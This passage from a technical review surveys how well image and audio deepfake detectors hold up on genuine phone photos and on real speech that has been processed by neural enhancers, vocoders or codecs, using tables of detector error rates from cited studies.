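A much larger test gives only partial support. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on phone photographs from the web, with most of the detectors tested on 9,115 pictures. They set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate, first on older GAN images and then on a recent mixture of real and generated images. The table shows five of the detectors.

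| Detector | AUC on recent images | Phone photos flagged, older threshold | Phone photos flagged, recent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 46.6% | 60.2% |

With the recent threshold, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the phone photographs. These rates mostly show that the detectors failed on recent images. A detector with an AUC of 0.5 has an equal error rate of about 50%, so it flags about half of all real images, whatever camera took them. CNNDetection flagged far fewer than half of the phone photographs, but Effort flagged far more, so phone photographs do seem to be particularly difficult for Effort.

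von Stryk and Keuper also compared phones that use a lot of neural processing with phones that use none. Heavier processing went with more false alarms for two detectors and fewer for four, and made no clear difference for the other six. They think newer phones remove noise that some detectors mistake for a sign of generation. If so, the effect of noise reduction can be the reverse of the one in the Gaussian example, depending on what the detector has learned.

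However, the photographs came mostly from old phones. Of about 676,000 photographs from models with a known release date, only 212 were from models released in 2021 or later, so the test provides little evidence about current phones. According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), phones are starting to use generative networks that can invent detail in zoomed and night-time pictures and can subtly alter a face. Such a picture would contain generated texture even though someone took it with a camera.

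### When software processes real speech

The evidence of false alarms is stronger for speech. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used detector, XLSR with AASIST, on real speech that neural networks had cleaned up. It labelled 82% of these recordings as fake. It might have mislabelled some of them before the clean-up too, since it did little better than chance on one collection of speech recorded outside a studio.

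Real speech that has passed through a vocoder caused even more errors. The detector recognised only 2% of one such collection and 10% of another as real. The words and the speaker had not changed, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors probably use vocoder traces as a shortcut.

Clean-up software can sometimes improve detection. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that detectors made fewer errors on noisy and compressed recordings, both real and fake, after the recordings were processed with Adobe's speech enhancer. If a detector has trouble with noise, the benefit of removing it may outweigh the harm from any new traces the enhancer leaves.

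Neural codecs raise the same problem, because phone and messaging services can use them to compress genuine calls, while speech generators use them to produce sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) tested detectors on real and fake speech that had been passed through seven neural codecs. Performance fell most for detectors that had been trained to treat codec copies of real speech as fake. The equal error rate of one of these, XLS-R-2B, rose from 1% to 51% on the FoR benchmark.

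Kim, Park and colleagues compressed only the real speech or only the fake speech at a time, because an equal error rate doesn't show whether real speech began to look fake or fake speech began to look real. At low bit rates, two common codecs, DAC and EnCodec, mainly made real speech harder to recognise as real, while X-Codec had more effect on fakes.

Abdullah and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a detector called PCL-NET. It is trained on each recording in both original and compressed form, with a loss that penalises differences between its internal representations of the two. The table gives equal error rates, including those on CodecFake+ and CDD, which both contain speech from codec-based generators.

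| Detector | FoR, original | FoR, after neural codecs | CodecFake+ | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS, no codec training | 10.2% | 38.6% | 24.3% | 31.3% |
| XLS-R-2B, codec copies labelled fake | 1.0% | 51.2% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| PCL-NET, trained to ignore codecs | 2.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% | 23.1% |

PCL-NET performed far better on compressed speech. On speech from codec-based generators, it did worse than XLS-R-SLS in one collection and better in the other, but it made far more errors than XLS-R-2B in both. A codec's decoder leaves similar traces in a genuine call and in generated speech. A detector that relies on those traces will flag the genuine call, but ignoring them means losing some of the best evidence that speech is fake.
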